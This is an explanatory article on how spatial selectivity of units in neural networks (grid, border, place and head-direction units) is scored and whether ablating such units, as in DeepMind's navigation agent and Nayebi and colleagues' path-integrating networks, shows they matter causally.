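# Do Strongly Spatially Selective Units Matter Causally for What a Neural Network Does?

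## How spatial selectivity is scored and how a unit's importance is tested

An artificial neural network is made of simple computing elements called units. Each unit combines the numbers it receives into a single number, its activity, and passes that on. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, researchers usually count the whole output of one filter, called a channel, as one unit. When a network learns to keep track of a position, or to steer an agent such as a simulated animal or a game character, some of its units come to respond mainly at certain places, in certain directions or near walls. A unit's spatial selectivity is how strongly its activity depends on these things. Neuroscientists had earlier found cells that respond in the same ways in the brains of rats, and researchers named the units after those cells.

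Researchers disagree about whether a network relies more on strongly spatially selective units than on its other units. One view is that it does. The AI company DeepMind took this view of its own navigation agent, calling the agent's grid-like units critical because silencing them impaired its navigation. In *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) consider it largely settled that animals use grid cells, whose activity forms a hexagonal pattern over the floor, to keep track of their own position. The opposite view is that selective units are by-products. If a network has thousands of units and its input changes as the agent moves, the activity of some units will vary neatly with position whether or not the rest of the network uses it. Selective units may therefore differ from the others only in being easier for an observer to notice.

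The dispute began in image recognition. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed units one at a time from trained image classifiers and compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity, a number from 0 (equally active for every class of image) to 1 (active for one class only). In a small network for handwritten digits the two were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a network for small colour photographs the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. The finding has held up for overall accuracy, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed that removing one selective unit can badly hurt recognition of particular classes, and *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023)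 found that such units matter early in training and much less later. Morcos and colleagues tested only class selectivity, so their results do not show whether units selective for places, headings or walls matter.

### Rate maps and the types of unit

Most of the spatial scores start from a rate map, a map of a unit's average activity at each position. In *Not so griddy* (2024), Redman, Acosta and colleagues sent a simulated agent along 1,000 paths through a square arena 2.2 metres wide, divided the floor into 20 by 20 bins, and averaged each unit's activity over the time the agent spent in each bin. Rate maps for animals are made the same way, with activity measured in spikes (a nerve cell's brief electrical pulses) per second. Many researchers then smooth the map, but Redman and colleagues did not, so that smoothing could not introduce patterns.

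The names describe what the map looks like:

- A *place unit* is active in one or a few spots. Place cells, in a rat's hippocampus, fire fast in one small part of an enclosure and much more slowly elsewhere.
- A *grid unit* is active at many spots that form a hexagonal lattice. Grid cells, which Hafting and colleagues described in 2005, sit in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region with close connections to the hippocampus.
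- A *border unit* is active along a wall. Border cells occur in the same cortex and mostly fire along one wall of the enclosure.
- A *head-direction unit* is active for one heading. Head-direction cells fire when the animal faces a particular way.
- A *band unit* is active in parallel stripes. Krupic and colleagues reported cells of roughly this kind in rats in 2012, with less distinct stripes than networks produce.

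Many units fit none of these descriptions. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained networks of 100 units to track a position and found grid-like, border and band-like units. Most of the remaining units also had stable maps, with one large irregular patch or several scattered ones. Researchers call such units heterogeneous. The label means only that a unit misses the thresholds for the named types. It doesn't indicate how much the unit's activity depends on position.

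### The scores

To compute a grid score, a researcher first takes the rate map's autocorrelation: lay a copy of the map over the original, shift it, record how well the two agree, and repeat for every possible shift. A hexagonal lattice agrees with itself whenever the shift carries one active spot onto another. Its autocorrelation therefore has a peak at the centre, where the shift is zero, and a ring of six peaks around it. The researcher masks out the central peak, rotates what is left, and correlates the rotated version with the unrotated one. With $\rho_\theta$ for the correlation after a turn of $\theta$ degrees,

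$$\text{grid score} = \frac{\rho_{60}+\rho_{120}}{2} \;-\; \frac{\rho_{30}+\rho_{90}+\rho_{150}}{3}.$$

Six evenly spaced peaks line up with one another when the pattern is rotated by 60 or 120 degrees, and fall in the gaps when it is rotated by 30, 90 or 150. Without the subtraction, a plain ring with no peaks would score as a hexagon, because it matches itself at every angle. The subtraction also lowers the score of other regular patterns. A square lattice repeats at 90 degrees, so the rectangular grids that Cueva and Wei's networks formed in square arenas would score low.

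Some laboratories use a stricter version. *Intrinsic Bipolar Head‐Direction Cells in the Medial Entorhinal Cortex* takes the smallest difference between any correlation in the first group and any in the second. Suppose a map's correlations are 0.8 and 0.6 at 60 and 120 degrees, and 0.1, 0 and 0.3 at 30, 90 and 150 degrees. The averaging formula gives 0.57 and the strict one gives 0.3.

The border score compares how much of a wall a unit's active region covers with how far the region lies from the walls:

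$$\text{border score} = \frac{c-d}{c+d}.$$

Here $c$ is the largest fraction of any single wall that the region touches, and $d$ is the region's average distance from the nearest wall, weighted by activity and normalised. Before scoring, Redman and colleagues blank out every bin below 30 per cent of the map's maximum, then every remaining patch smaller than 200 square centimetres. A strip that runs the length of a wall and stays close to it scores near 1. A patch in the middle of the room touches no wall, so $c$ is 0 and the score is −1. Redman and colleagues found no existing measure for stripes, so they created the band score, which is the highest correlation between the rate map and any of a set of regular wave patterns.

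Heading needs no rate map, only the unit's average activity $a_k$ for each direction $\theta_k$. The usual score is the length of the resultant vector,

$$R = \frac{\left|\sum_k a_k e^{i\theta_k}\right|}{\sum_k a_k}.$$

Each heading can be drawn as an arrow pointing in that direction, with a length proportional to the unit's activity there. When the arrows are joined tip to tail, the score is the straight-line distance from start to finish divided by the total length of the arrows. A unit that is active for a single heading scores 1, and one that is equally active for all headings scores 0. A unit that responds equally to north and south and to nothing else also scores 0, because its two arrows cancel.

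Spatial information presupposes no particular shape. It measures how unevenly a unit spreads its activity over the places the agent visits:

$$I = \sum_i p_i\,\frac{a_i}{\bar a}\,\log_2\frac{a_i}{\bar a},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of time the agent spends in bin $i$, $a_i$ the unit's average activity there, and $\bar a$ its average activity overall. The formula goes back to Skaggs, McNaughton and colleagues, in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Deciphering the Hippocampal Code*, a paper from the early 1990s that treats a nerve cell as a communication channel with the rat's location as input and spikes as output. In a short enough moment the cell either fires once or stays silent, and the chance of a spike is proportional to its firing rate at that location. Skaggs and colleagues put those chances into the standard formula for mutual information and kept the largest terms, which gives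 a rate in bits per second. Dividing by the cell's mean firing rate gives bits per spike, the version above. If a cell fires only on the left half of a platform where the rat spends half its time, someone who cannot see the rat but hears of a spike gains one bit, since the spike rules out half the possibilities. For a cell that fires only in one quarter the gain is two bits.

A small example shows what the score responds to. Let an agent visit four places equally often. Unit A has average activity 4, 0, 0, 0 in them, and unit B has 1.5, 1, 1, 0.5, so both have an overall average of 1. For A, only the first place contributes:

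$$I_A = \tfrac14 \times 4 \times \log_2 4 = 2 \text{ bits}.$$

For B, the two middle places contribute nothing, because the logarithm of 1 is 0:

$$I_B = \tfrac14\left(1.5\log_2 1.5 + 0.5\log_2 0.5\right) \approx 0.09 \text{ bits}.$$

A's score is about twenty times B's. Doubling A's activity to 8, 0, 0, 0 also doubles its average, so every ratio stays the same and the score is still 2 bits. The score would also be 2 bits if A's activity were a thousandth as large, so it doesn't measure how strongly a unit can affect the rest of the network.

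The score in bits also needs care when the unit is artificial, because artificial units output graded numbers instead of spikes. If a unit always outputs the same number in the same place, B's output gives more information about position than A's. An output of 1.5 or 0.5 from B identifies one place and an output of 1 leaves two, which gives 1.5 bits on average. A's output only separates one place from the other three, which gives 0.81 bits. The formula also fails for units whose activity can go below zero, as it can in Cueva and Wei's networks, because a negative ratio has no logarithm. Redman and colleagues warn that a chance burst of activity in a single bin can inflate the score.

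### Cut-offs and shuffle tests

By convention, a unit is usually classed as a grid unit if its grid score is above 0.3 and as a border unit if its border score is above 0.5. Units with grid scores of 0.29 and 0.31 behave almost identically but fall into different categories, and the two versions of the grid score can classify the same map differently.

A shuffle test compares a cell's score with chance instead of with a fixed number. The researcher shifts the record of the cell's activity in time relative to the record of the animal's positions, which leaves both records intact but breaks the link between them, and then recomputes the score. Repeating this many times shows how high the score can get by chance. Skaggs and colleagues shifted each record 100 times and counted a cell as spatial if its real information rate was more than 2.29 standard deviations above the shuffled average. *Impaired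 spatial coding and neuronal hyperactivity in the medial entorhinal cortex*, a mouse study from 2026, pooled more than 110,000 shuffled scores of each kind. It set its cut-offs at the 95th percentile for grid cells (0.468) and border cells (0.547), and at the 99th percentile for head-direction cells (0.250). A cell with a grid score of 0.4 would pass the conventional cut-off but not the one in this study.

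*A non-spatial account of place and grid cells based on clustering models* applied this test to models by shuffling the activity of model units 500 times per simulation and using the strictest resulting threshold. But passing the test is only modest evidence. As *Framing of grid cells within and beyond navigation boundaries* points out, the ordinary shuffle destroys all relation between activity and place, so it can show that a cell has some spatial tuning but not that the tuning has a particular pattern. Artificial units pose a further problem because a researcher can simulate as many paths as the computer allows, and with enough paths even very weak tuning will beat chance.

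### Path integration and the standard network

Many of the experiments use one task. Path integration means keeping an estimate of one's position by adding up one's own movements, as a sailor does by dead reckoning. If the agent is at $z(t)$ and moves with speed $v(t)$ in direction $\theta(t)$ for a short time $\Delta t$, then

$$z(t+1) = z(t) + v(t)\,\Delta t\,[\cos\theta(t), \sin\theta(t)].$$

Dorrell and Whittington explain why grid cells seem suited to path integration. With place cells, updating position is easy because the active cell and the step together determine the next cell, but the animal needs a separate cell for every position. If each cell instead fires at several scattered spots, fewer cells can cover the same space. But one active cell is then not enough to determine what follows, and the brain has to learn the successor of each combination of active cells separately. Grid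 cells come in modules whose members share one lattice and differ only by a shift. Within a module, the active cell and the step again determine the next cell, wherever the animal is in the room. This gives a reason, before any experiment, to expect a network that path-integrates to depend on its grid units.

The network that researchers usually train on the task is recurrent, meaning that its units feed back into themselves from one time step to the next, so that it can remember. Redman and colleagues write it as

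$$r(t+1) = \sigma\big(W_{\text{rec}}\,r(t) + W_{\text{in}}\,u(t)\big), \qquad \hat p(t+1) = W_{\text{out}}\,r(t+1).$$

The input $u(t)$ holds only the direction and speed of movement. The vector $r(t)$ holds the activities of the recurrent layer, which has 4,096 units in their network, and the function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$. The output $\hat p$ has 512 units, each trained to match the activity of a simulated place cell with its centre somewhere in the arena. At the start of a path, the network receives the place-cell activities for the true starting point, then only movement input for 20 steps. Redman and colleagues read out the network's position estimate by averaging the centres of the three most active output units. The decoding error is the distance from that point to the agent's true position, and earlier work counted an error under 10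 centimetres as a success.

The researchers define the place cells in this design, which serve as the network's training targets. The experiments examine the grid, border and band units, which emerge in the recurrent layer without being specified. These units still depend partly on the design. Each target is a narrow bump of activity minus a broader one, and Dorrell and Whittington note that this shape is vital to the hexagonal patterns in models of this family and fits real place cells less well than a plain bump does. Results about grid units in such a network therefore come from a network whose designers chose targets that favour those units.

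### Finding out whether the network uses a unit

The most common test is ablation, which means disabling units in a trained network and measuring how much worse it performs. Ablation is also called lesioning, silencing, pruning or knockout. Redman and colleagues rank the recurrent units by one score, set the weights into and out of the top 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 per cent to zero, and measure the decoding error again.

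There are other ways to silence a unit, and the choice affects the result. Morcos and colleagues tried holding a unit's activity at zero and holding it at its average, and found that holding it at the average did more damage. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) objects that either method can push a network into a state it never enters in normal operation, so the damage may come from the unusual value rather than the loss of the unit. That study instead gives the unit the value it takes on a different input.

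In a second, closely related kind of test, the researcher sets a unit to a chosen value, or raises or lowers its activity, and observes what the network does. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) switches off the eight units whose activity follows location most closely, or multiplies their output by 2.25 or 0.30, and records where the agent then stops. Such tests can give better evidence than ablation. Almost any damage makes a network perform worse, but if raising one unit's activity moves the agent to the place that the unit's map predicts, damage is a poor explanation.

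Exclusion analysis does not alter the network. The researcher records the activity of many units and trains a new decoder to predict the agent's position from the recordings, then removes the most selective units from the data and retrains the decoder from scratch. If the error barely rises, the remaining units carry enough information to locate the agent. The method cannot show whether the network uses the position information in either group of units.

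Both ablation and exclusion need a random control that uses the same number of units, chosen without regard to their score. A network that loses a quarter of its recurrent layer will usually get worse whichever quarter it is, so the importance of grid units should be judged by how much more damage their removal causes than the control does. Redman and colleagues drew ten random sets for each of five separately trained networks, which also shows how much the damage varies by chance. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds* adds a finer comparison by switching off successive blocks of eight units from the top of the ranking to the bottom. However, a random control matches the number of units removed but not, for instance, how active they were, and where most of a layer is selective, a random set will be mostly selective too.

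These tests concern three properties that are easy to confuse. A group of units is informative if someone can work out the agent's position from its activity, which selectivity scores and exclusion analyses assess. The group is necessary if the network does worse without it, which ablation tests. It is sufficient if the network can still do the task after every other unit in the layer is removed, which requires a separate experiment. Any of the three properties can occur without the others. If two informative units are exact copies, the network may manage without either one but not without both. A unit with the same activity everywhere has zero spatial information, yet other units may not work without its steady input.

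Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, object that removing one unit at a time can make a property look unimportant when the network depends on it but several units share it. Removing units in large groups partly addresses this problem. Their second objection applies even to group removal. Ablation removes units from a network that was trained with them, so it can show what the trained network relies on, but not whether the network needed to develop selective units. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training objective that rewards or penalizes selectivity, and compared the resulting networks.

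## DeepMind's navigation agent: silencing grid units lowers its score

The best early evidence that a network relies on its spatially selective units is DeepMind's *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*. Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) built a simulated agent that learns to return to a hidden goal. They silenced its most grid-like units as a group, measured how often the agent still reached the goal, and compared the effect with two controls.

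### How the agent works

The agent contains a network that Banino and colleagues first trained separately on path integration, in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide. At each step, a recurrent layer of 128 units receives the current speed and rate of turning. This layer is a long short-term memory (LSTM), in which learned gates control what the units keep from earlier steps. The LSTM feeds a "linear layer" of 512 units, where each unit's activity is a weighted sum of its inputs and can be negative. The linear layer feeds the outputs, which are trained to match simulated place cells and head-direction cells. After 15 seconds of movement, the trained network's estimate of its position was off by 16 centimetres on average, compared with 91 centimetres for an untrained network.

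During training, Banino and colleagues used dropout, silencing a random half of the linear layer's units at every time step to discourage the outputs from depending on any single unit. They classed a unit in this layer as a grid unit if its grid score exceeded 0.37, the 95th percentile of the scores they got after moving the active patches in the rate maps to random positions. Of the 512 units, 129 (25.2 per cent) passed, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. Another 10.2 per cent resembled head-direction cells, and 8.7 per cent resembled border cells. The share of grid units averaged 23 per cent over 100 retrainings, but none appeared without dropout or a similar constraint.

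Banino and colleagues built the agent by putting a version of this network with 256 linear units into a larger system. The path integrator in this version receives noisy velocity signals and, about 5 per cent of the time, an estimate of place and heading from a vision module that processes the agent's view. About 55 of the linear units (21.4 per cent) passed the grid test. A second LSTM, the policy network, chooses among six movements and learns from reward (reinforcement learning). Its inputs are the processed image, the last reward, the last action, the linear layer's current activity, and the linear layer's activity stored when the agent last reached the goal. Banino and colleagues call the stored activity the "goal grid code", though they note that the layer also contains head-direction and border units. "Goal code" is a safer name, since roughly four fifths of the layer's units are not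 grid units.

The main test took place in an arena 2.5 metres wide with an unmarked goal. Each time the agent reached the goal, it earned 10 points and reappeared at a random spot, from which it had to find its way back. The standard agent averaged 289 points per 90-second episode, or about 29 arrivals.

In theory, grid units should help here. Each is active at regularly spaced positions, so a set of them with one spacing gives position only as a remainder, much as a clock gives the hour but not the day. Suppose an agent in a corridor has two sets, with spacings of 3 and 4 metres, and the goal is 5 metres ahead. Between the agent and the goal, the remainder shifts by 2 metres in the first set (5 less 3) and 1 metre in the second (5 less 4). No other distance under 12 metres gives that pair of shifts. A network that compares the current code with the goal code could therefore compute the distance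 and direction to the goal, even across ground the agent has never crossed. Neuroscientists call this vector-based navigation, and Banino and colleagues designed the agent to test it.

### The ablation

Banino and colleagues trained agents for this experiment with 20 per cent of the goal code silenced, because a policy network that has always received a complete goal code might fail altogether when part of it disappears. They drew a new random set of units to silence every 100 training steps. They then ranked the best-performing agent's linear units by grid score and set the top 64, a quarter of the goal code, to zero for 100 episodes. The agent's average score over those episodes was 126.1.

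For the first control, they silenced a random quarter of the same agent's goal code, sparing strongly directional units, and the agent averaged 152.5. Its score was about 17 per cent lower after the grid lesion than after the random one. The effect size (the difference divided by the typical spread of scores between episodes) was 0.38, with a published 95 per cent interval of 0.34 to 0.42.

The second control is more informative because a random quarter of the layer will include some grid units. For this control, Banino and colleagues picked out units that failed the grid test, were not strongly directional, and had between 3 and 13 active patches, the same range as the grid units. They found 174 such "patchy" units among the 256. Silencing 64 of them gave a score of 151.7, almost the same as the random lesion. Drawing a new 64 for every episode made no qualitative difference. An accepted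 manuscript of the paper lists 152.5 as the score for non-grid units, but the methods and the supplement show that it is the score for the random set.

| Agent in the square arena | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard agent, intact | 289 |
| Agent with place-cell input instead | 238 |
| Lesion agent, intact | not reported |
| Lesion agent, 64 random units silenced | 152.5 |
| Lesion agent, 64 patchy non-grid units silenced | 151.7 |
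| Lesion agent, 64 most grid-like units silenced | 126.1 |
| Agents trained without any goal code | 123.2 |
| Baseline agent with neither grid nor place input | 112.1 |

Banino and colleagues also tested whether the lesion damaged the network's representation of the goal, by training a decoder to read the straight-line distance to the goal from the policy network's activity. The correlation between decoded and true distance was 0.45 after the random lesion and 0.38 after the grid lesion, so some information about the goal survived both.

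### How large the effect is

The grid lesion led to between two and three fewer arrivals per episode than the random lesion. The effect size of 0.38 is small to medium by the usual conventions. Together with the 26-point gap, it implies that scores typically varied by about 70 points from one episode to the next. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, an episode with the random lesion would score higher than one with the grid lesion about 61 per cent of the time.

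The published interval also looks too narrow. With 100 episodes in each condition, the formula in the supplement gives a standard error of about 0.14, which makes the interval roughly 0.10 to 0.66. Leaving out the formula's square root reproduces the printed figures. The wider interval still excludes zero, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance variation between episodes. But all the episodes came from one trained agent, so neither interval covers variation between agents, and a second agent might show a larger difference or none.

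Banino and colleagues don't report what the lesion agent scored when intact, so it is hard to say how much of its ability the lesion removed. If it scored anywhere near the standard agent's 289, silencing any 64 units lowered its score by well over 100 points, and silencing the most grid-like ones lowered it by another 26. Most of the drop would then have nothing to do with grid scores. The bottom of the table shows that after the grid lesion the agent scored about as well as agents that had never had a goal code, which could suggest that the lesion removed the code's whole benefit. The comparison is loose because agents trained without the code had a whole training run to learn other ways of searching, while the lesioned agent was using a policy learned with most of the code present.

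Banino and colleagues attribute the mild effect to their training procedure. They argue that an agent trained with random parts of its goal code missing learns not to depend heavily on any one part, and that animals are not trained this way. This explanation is plausible, and such training would tend to reduce both the damage from each lesion and the difference between the two. It remains a conjecture, because testing it would require an agent that was not trained this way and still functioned after a lesion.

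### Two tests of the whole layer

In another test, Banino and colleagues froze a trained agent's weights and let it reach the goal six times. They then replaced the goal code with the linear layer's activity from a random point the agent had visited. The agent went straight to that point and circled it, although no goal was there. This is strong evidence that the policy network uses the goal code as a destination. Damage can't explain the result, since the agent still navigated well.

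In the remaining test, Banino and colleagues trained agents that never received a goal code. These agents scored 123.2 on average, not far above the 112.1 of the baseline agent, which learned from images and reward alone. The researchers conclude that the goal code is critical for vector-based navigation.

Both tests change all 256 values at once, so the grid, border, head-direction and patchy units all change together. If the policy network ignored every grid unit and read the destination from the patchy ones, the fake code would still send the agent to the wrong place, and withholding the code would still hurt performance. The two results therefore show that the layer matters, but not which of its units do. A more specific test would take the grid units' values from one place and the other units' values from another, then check which place the agent headed for.

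The comparison between agents has the same limitation. The agent with place-cell input received the true activity of simulated place and head-direction cells, and it scored 238 against the standard agent's 289. In a set of multi-room mazes the gap was wider, 258.8 against 346.5, and a professional human player scored 261. Banino and colleagues also built an agent with the same path-integrating network whose policy network received the place and heading outputs instead of the linear layer, and it did substantially worse than the standard agent. These results are good evidence that the learned linear layer is a better input for a policy network than a place code. But the agents differ in all the information about position that the policy network receives, and no agent had the learned layer without its grid units.

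### What the lesion does and doesn't isolate

Only the ablation separates the effect of grid units from that of other units. Banino and colleagues silenced units in one copy of the layer, the stored goal code, and left the current code alone, so the agent's representation of its own position was intact. The result is therefore evidence about how the agent remembers and uses a destination. Other researchers tested whether a network needs grid units for path integration by pruning path integrators directly.

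The choice of controls also limits the conclusion. The patchy units are spatially selective too, since each is active in several distinct places. The experiment compares hexagonal tuning with irregular tuning, and both with a random mixture, in a layer where nearly every unit is tuned to position. It can't show that strongly selective units matter more than weakly selective ones, because the lesion agent had few weakly selective units to compare.

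The grid lesion may also have removed some information about heading. Both controls spared strongly directional units, but Banino and colleagues describe no such exemption for the grid lesion. In the first network, 14 of the 129 grid units were also directional. If the lesioned agent was similar, the grid lesion silenced a few units of a kind that Banino and colleagues considered crucial. They also did not match the silenced groups for how active the units were. Setting a unit to zero distorts the goal code more if its normal activity is far from zero, regardless of the shape of its map.

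### Are the units grid-like at all?

Later work questioned whether the units are really grid-like. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, retrained the path-integrating network and got amorphous patterns that only occasionally looked hexagonal. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, then compared the published maps with low-pass filtered noise, which is made by filling a map with random numbers and smoothing away the fine detail to leave randomly placed blobs. The units in the DeepMind network had grid scores no higher than these noise maps. Even the 25 most grid-like units looked much less regular than grid cells recorded in animals.

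Sorscher and colleagues can explain why only a few units have nearly hexagonal rate maps. A rate map can be built by adding up sets of stripes. Three sets with equal spacing, turned 60 degrees from one another, form a hexagonal lattice, while most other mixtures form irregular blobs. Training on the place-cell targets favours a certain stripe spacing but no particular mixture of directions. Because the linear units can have negative activity, nothing else favours hexagons either, so the few near-hexagons arise by chance. When Sorscher and colleagues prevented negative activity and used place-cell targets with an inhibitory surround, regular hexagons appeared reliably.

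Banino and colleagues had tested their units against chance, but the two findings probably differ because their baseline was easier to beat. They moved active patches to random positions, which leaves some bunched together and others far apart. The blobs in smoothed noise tend to keep a certain distance from one another, so a map with evenly spaced but irregular blobs can beat the random-position baseline without beating the smoothed-noise one.

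Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, repeat the objection and add that the DeepMind design produces no lattices of any kind without dropout. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, report grid-like behaviour even in feedforward networks trained on non-spatial tasks. They take this as a sign that grid coding is useful in general. It could equally mean that grid-like maps arise easily, in which case finding them is only weak evidence of what a network is doing.

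Banino and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Dorrell and Whittington describe a long exchange of rebuttals, but it was between Schaeffer's and Sorscher's groups and concerned the place-cell targets in Sorscher's networks. Sorscher's group accepts that grid units can matter, and reports that removing the highest-scoring units from its own network badly impaired path integration.

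The ablation result stands despite this objection, because the agent did worse without its top-scoring units, whatever their maps looked like. The objection also concerns the 512 units of the first network, not the agent's 256, although the agent's layer has the same design and probably the same weakness. But the objection does undermine the explanation for the result. If high scores are accidents among irregular maps, there is little reason for the high-scoring units to carry the remainders that vector-based navigation needs. Their importance would then have to come from something that happened to correlate with the score in this agent, such as stronger activity or directional tuning. Repeating the lesion in several agents would help settle this, but the agent's code used proprietary components that DeepMind could not release.

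## Virtual knockouts in a model of the entorhinal cortex: grid, border and heterogeneous units compared

DeepMind's lesion damaged an agent's stored goal and left the agent's representation of its own position intact. Nayebi, Attinger and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining heterogeneity in medial entorhinal cortex with task-driven neural networks*, removed units from networks trained only to path-integrate. They found that removing grid or border units had nearly the same effect as removing equally many heterogeneous units.

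The question came from neuroscience, where most cells in the medial entorhinal cortex fit none of the best-known types. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Nayebi (2025) classed 22 per cent of the recorded mouse cells as grid cells, 12 per cent as border cells and 66 per cent as heterogeneous, but noted that the true share of grid cells is closer to 2 to 3 per cent. *Multiscale relevance and informative encoding in neuronal spike trains* (2018) used a rat recording because it had the most grid cells, and even there 36 of the 65 cells were unclassified.

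Nayebi and colleagues tested whether the heterogeneous cells were mostly noise, which a model could ignore. They took 620 cells from 12 mice and predicted each cell's rate map from the cells of the other mice, fitting the prediction on a fifth of the floor and testing it on the rest. The typical correlation was above 0.8, and heterogeneous cells were at least as predictable as grid cells, so their odd-looking maps recur from mouse to mouse. That doesn't show that the brain uses them, and removing only the heterogeneous cells from a living mouse is very hard, so Nayebi and colleagues studied networks instead.

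### Choosing the networks

Nayebi and colleagues trained path integrators with five kinds of recurrent layer and four activation functions, and compared each network with the mice using the method they had used to compare mice with one another. The best match was a UGRNN (update-gate recurrent neural network), in which a learned gate controls how much of each unit's old activity carries over to the next step. It was trained to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, and its units could not have negative activity. It captured nearly all of the variation in the mouse cells' activity that could be predicted from other mice. An LSTM with the same targets and the same constraint did about as well, and the ablations used both networks.

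The UGRNN also reproduced the mixture of cell types, with a distribution of grid scores statistically indistinguishable from that of the mice. But for most architectures, an untrained network matched the mouse scores better than a trained one. The untrained UGRNN's cumulative distribution of grid scores differed from that of the mice by at most 12 percentage points, so if 22 per cent of the mouse cells pass the grid threshold, at least 10 per cent of the untrained network's units must pass it too. A grid score just above 0.3 is therefore weak evidence that training shaped a unit for path integration.

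### The ablations

Each network has a recurrent layer of 4,096 units, an intermediate layer of 4,096 units, and 512 outputs trained to match the place cells. Nayebi and colleagues ablated units in the intermediate layer, which best matched the mouse cells. They set the activity of every unit above the conventional grid threshold to zero and measured the decoding error. Then they raised the threshold in steps, so each ablation removed a smaller, more strongly grid-like group. They did the same for border units and, in a separate test, removed both types at once.

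| Units removed | Score thresholds | Share of the layer at the lowest threshold | Approximate number of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.3, 0.55, 0.8, 1.2 | 21–24% | 860–980 |
| Border | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 16–20% | 660–820 |
| Grid and border together | 0.3 and 0.5 | 35–41% | 1,430–1,680 |

For every ablation, the control removed the same number of heterogeneous units, drawn at random 100 times. The measure of damage was the relative increase in decoding error,

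$$\text{degradation} = \frac{e_{\text{ablated}} - e_{\text{intact}}}{e_{\text{intact}}}.$$

If the intact network were off by 10 centimetres on average, a degradation of 4 per cent would put it off by 10.4.

Ablating grid or border units alone raised the error by at most 1 to 4 per cent, as did the matching controls. At the stricter thresholds, removing heterogeneous units raised the error about as much as removing grid or border units in both networks. At the loosest thresholds, the UGRNN did slightly worse without its grid units than without heterogeneous ones, while the LSTM did slightly better. Some of the differences are tiny. The plot for one grid comparison runs only from −0.1 to 0.2 per cent, and 0.1 per cent is a tenth of a millimetre in a network with an error of 10 centimetres.

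### Why the damage was so small

Nayebi and colleagues used no dropout in the layer they ablated, so their networks became robust in some other way. Dropout would otherwise be the obvious explanation, since Banino and colleagues attributed the mild effect of their own lesion to a similar kind of training.

One possible explanation is the layer's size. The ablated layer has eight times as many units as the network has outputs, and 16 times as many as the goal code in DeepMind's agent. Training also included a small penalty on the squares of the weights, which favours spreading a signal across similar units. If one unit supplied an output with a weight of 1, the penalty would be 1. Four identical units with weights of a quarter each would supply the same signal with a penalty of 4 × 1/16, or 0.25. Removing one of the four would leave three quarters of the signal.

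The position estimate depends only on which three outputs are most active, so it misses some of the damage from an ablation. If an ablation weakens the input to every output by the same proportion, the same three outputs remain the most active and the estimate doesn't change. Removing a random quarter of a very large layer should have roughly this effect.

The most important detail is that the ablated units sit in the intermediate layer, which receives activity from the recurrent layer and passes its own forward to the outputs, with no route back. After an ablation, the network still adds up its movements as before, and only the final translation into place-cell activity suffers. Errors can't build up from one step to the next, as they could if the ablated units were part of the network's memory. The experiment therefore tests how the network reads out its position. It provides little evidence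 about which units do the integrating, although Nayebi and colleagues describe the result as being about path integration.

Each test path was also short, at 20 steps or 0.4 seconds of simulated movement, and the network received the true starting position. Even a network that always output that position would be wrong only by the distance the agent had moved.

### What a small loss can show

In these two networks, reading out position does not require grid or border units in the intermediate layer. After the combined ablation, that layer had no units left above either threshold, and the networks still worked, with losses plotted on a scale that stops at 8 per cent. This result challenges the view that a path integrator must express its position through hexagonal maps.

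Nayebi and colleagues also conclude that heterogeneous units are likely to be just as involved in path integration as grid and border units, but the ablations support this much less well. If removing either group lowers performance by 1 per cent, both groups may be important but overlap enough that each can stand in for the other, or neither may matter much. In the UGRNN, grid and border units made up 41 per cent of the layer and heterogeneous units the other 59 per cent. The network still worked when the grid and border units were removed together, and also when the same number of heterogeneous units were removed, which was about 70 per cent of them. By this test, most heterogeneous units are as dispensable as grid units.

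The agreement at strict thresholds is also less informative than it looks. Fewer units pass a higher threshold, so both the ablation and its control remove fewer units. When any two groups are small enough, removing either does almost no damage, so their effects will be similar. This weakens the comparison for the highest-scoring units, which matter most to the dispute over selectivity. Dividing each loss by the number of units removed would have made the thresholds comparable.

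More test paths would not fix this, since Nayebi and colleagues already evaluated each network on 20,000 paths, and 12 of their 16 comparisons between a named type and heterogeneous units reached significance at the 0.01 level. If each path counts as one observation, a difference of about 3 per cent of the typical spread between paths is enough to reach that level. Many of the differences are therefore real for these networks but tiny, and their direction at loose thresholds depends on the architecture. As with DeepMind's single agent, the statistics don't cover variation between training runs, and a second UGRNN might reverse the order. A more useful comparison would count how many of the 100 random draws did more damage than the grid ablation.

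A better experiment would remove units until the networks fail. One could remove half of the layer, then three quarters, then nine tenths, taking units of one type first, and see which order ruins the position estimate sooner. One could also keep only the grid units, or only an equal number of heterogeneous ones, and see which group still supports a good estimate. In a network with this much redundancy, differences between unit types may appear only after most units are removed.

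### What counts as heterogeneous

The control groups in two of the comparisons are also a problem because they can contain spatially selective units. In the grid comparison, a heterogeneous unit is any unit with a grid score of 0.3 or less, which includes border units. In the border comparison, the heterogeneous group can include grid units. Only the combined test uses a control group that excludes both.

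Even then, the label "heterogeneous" covers many kinds of unit. *Coordinating Cognition*, a review of the entorhinal cortex, lists head-direction cells, speed cells and cells that respond to the distance and direction of objects alongside grid and border cells. Nayebi and colleagues scored units only for grids and borders, so any other kind of unit would count as heterogeneous, however cleanly it was tuned, as would a unit that just missed a threshold. Some of the unclassified cells in the rat recording used by *Multiscale relevance and informative encoding in neuronal spike trains* had strong spatial tuning and nearly hexagonal maps.

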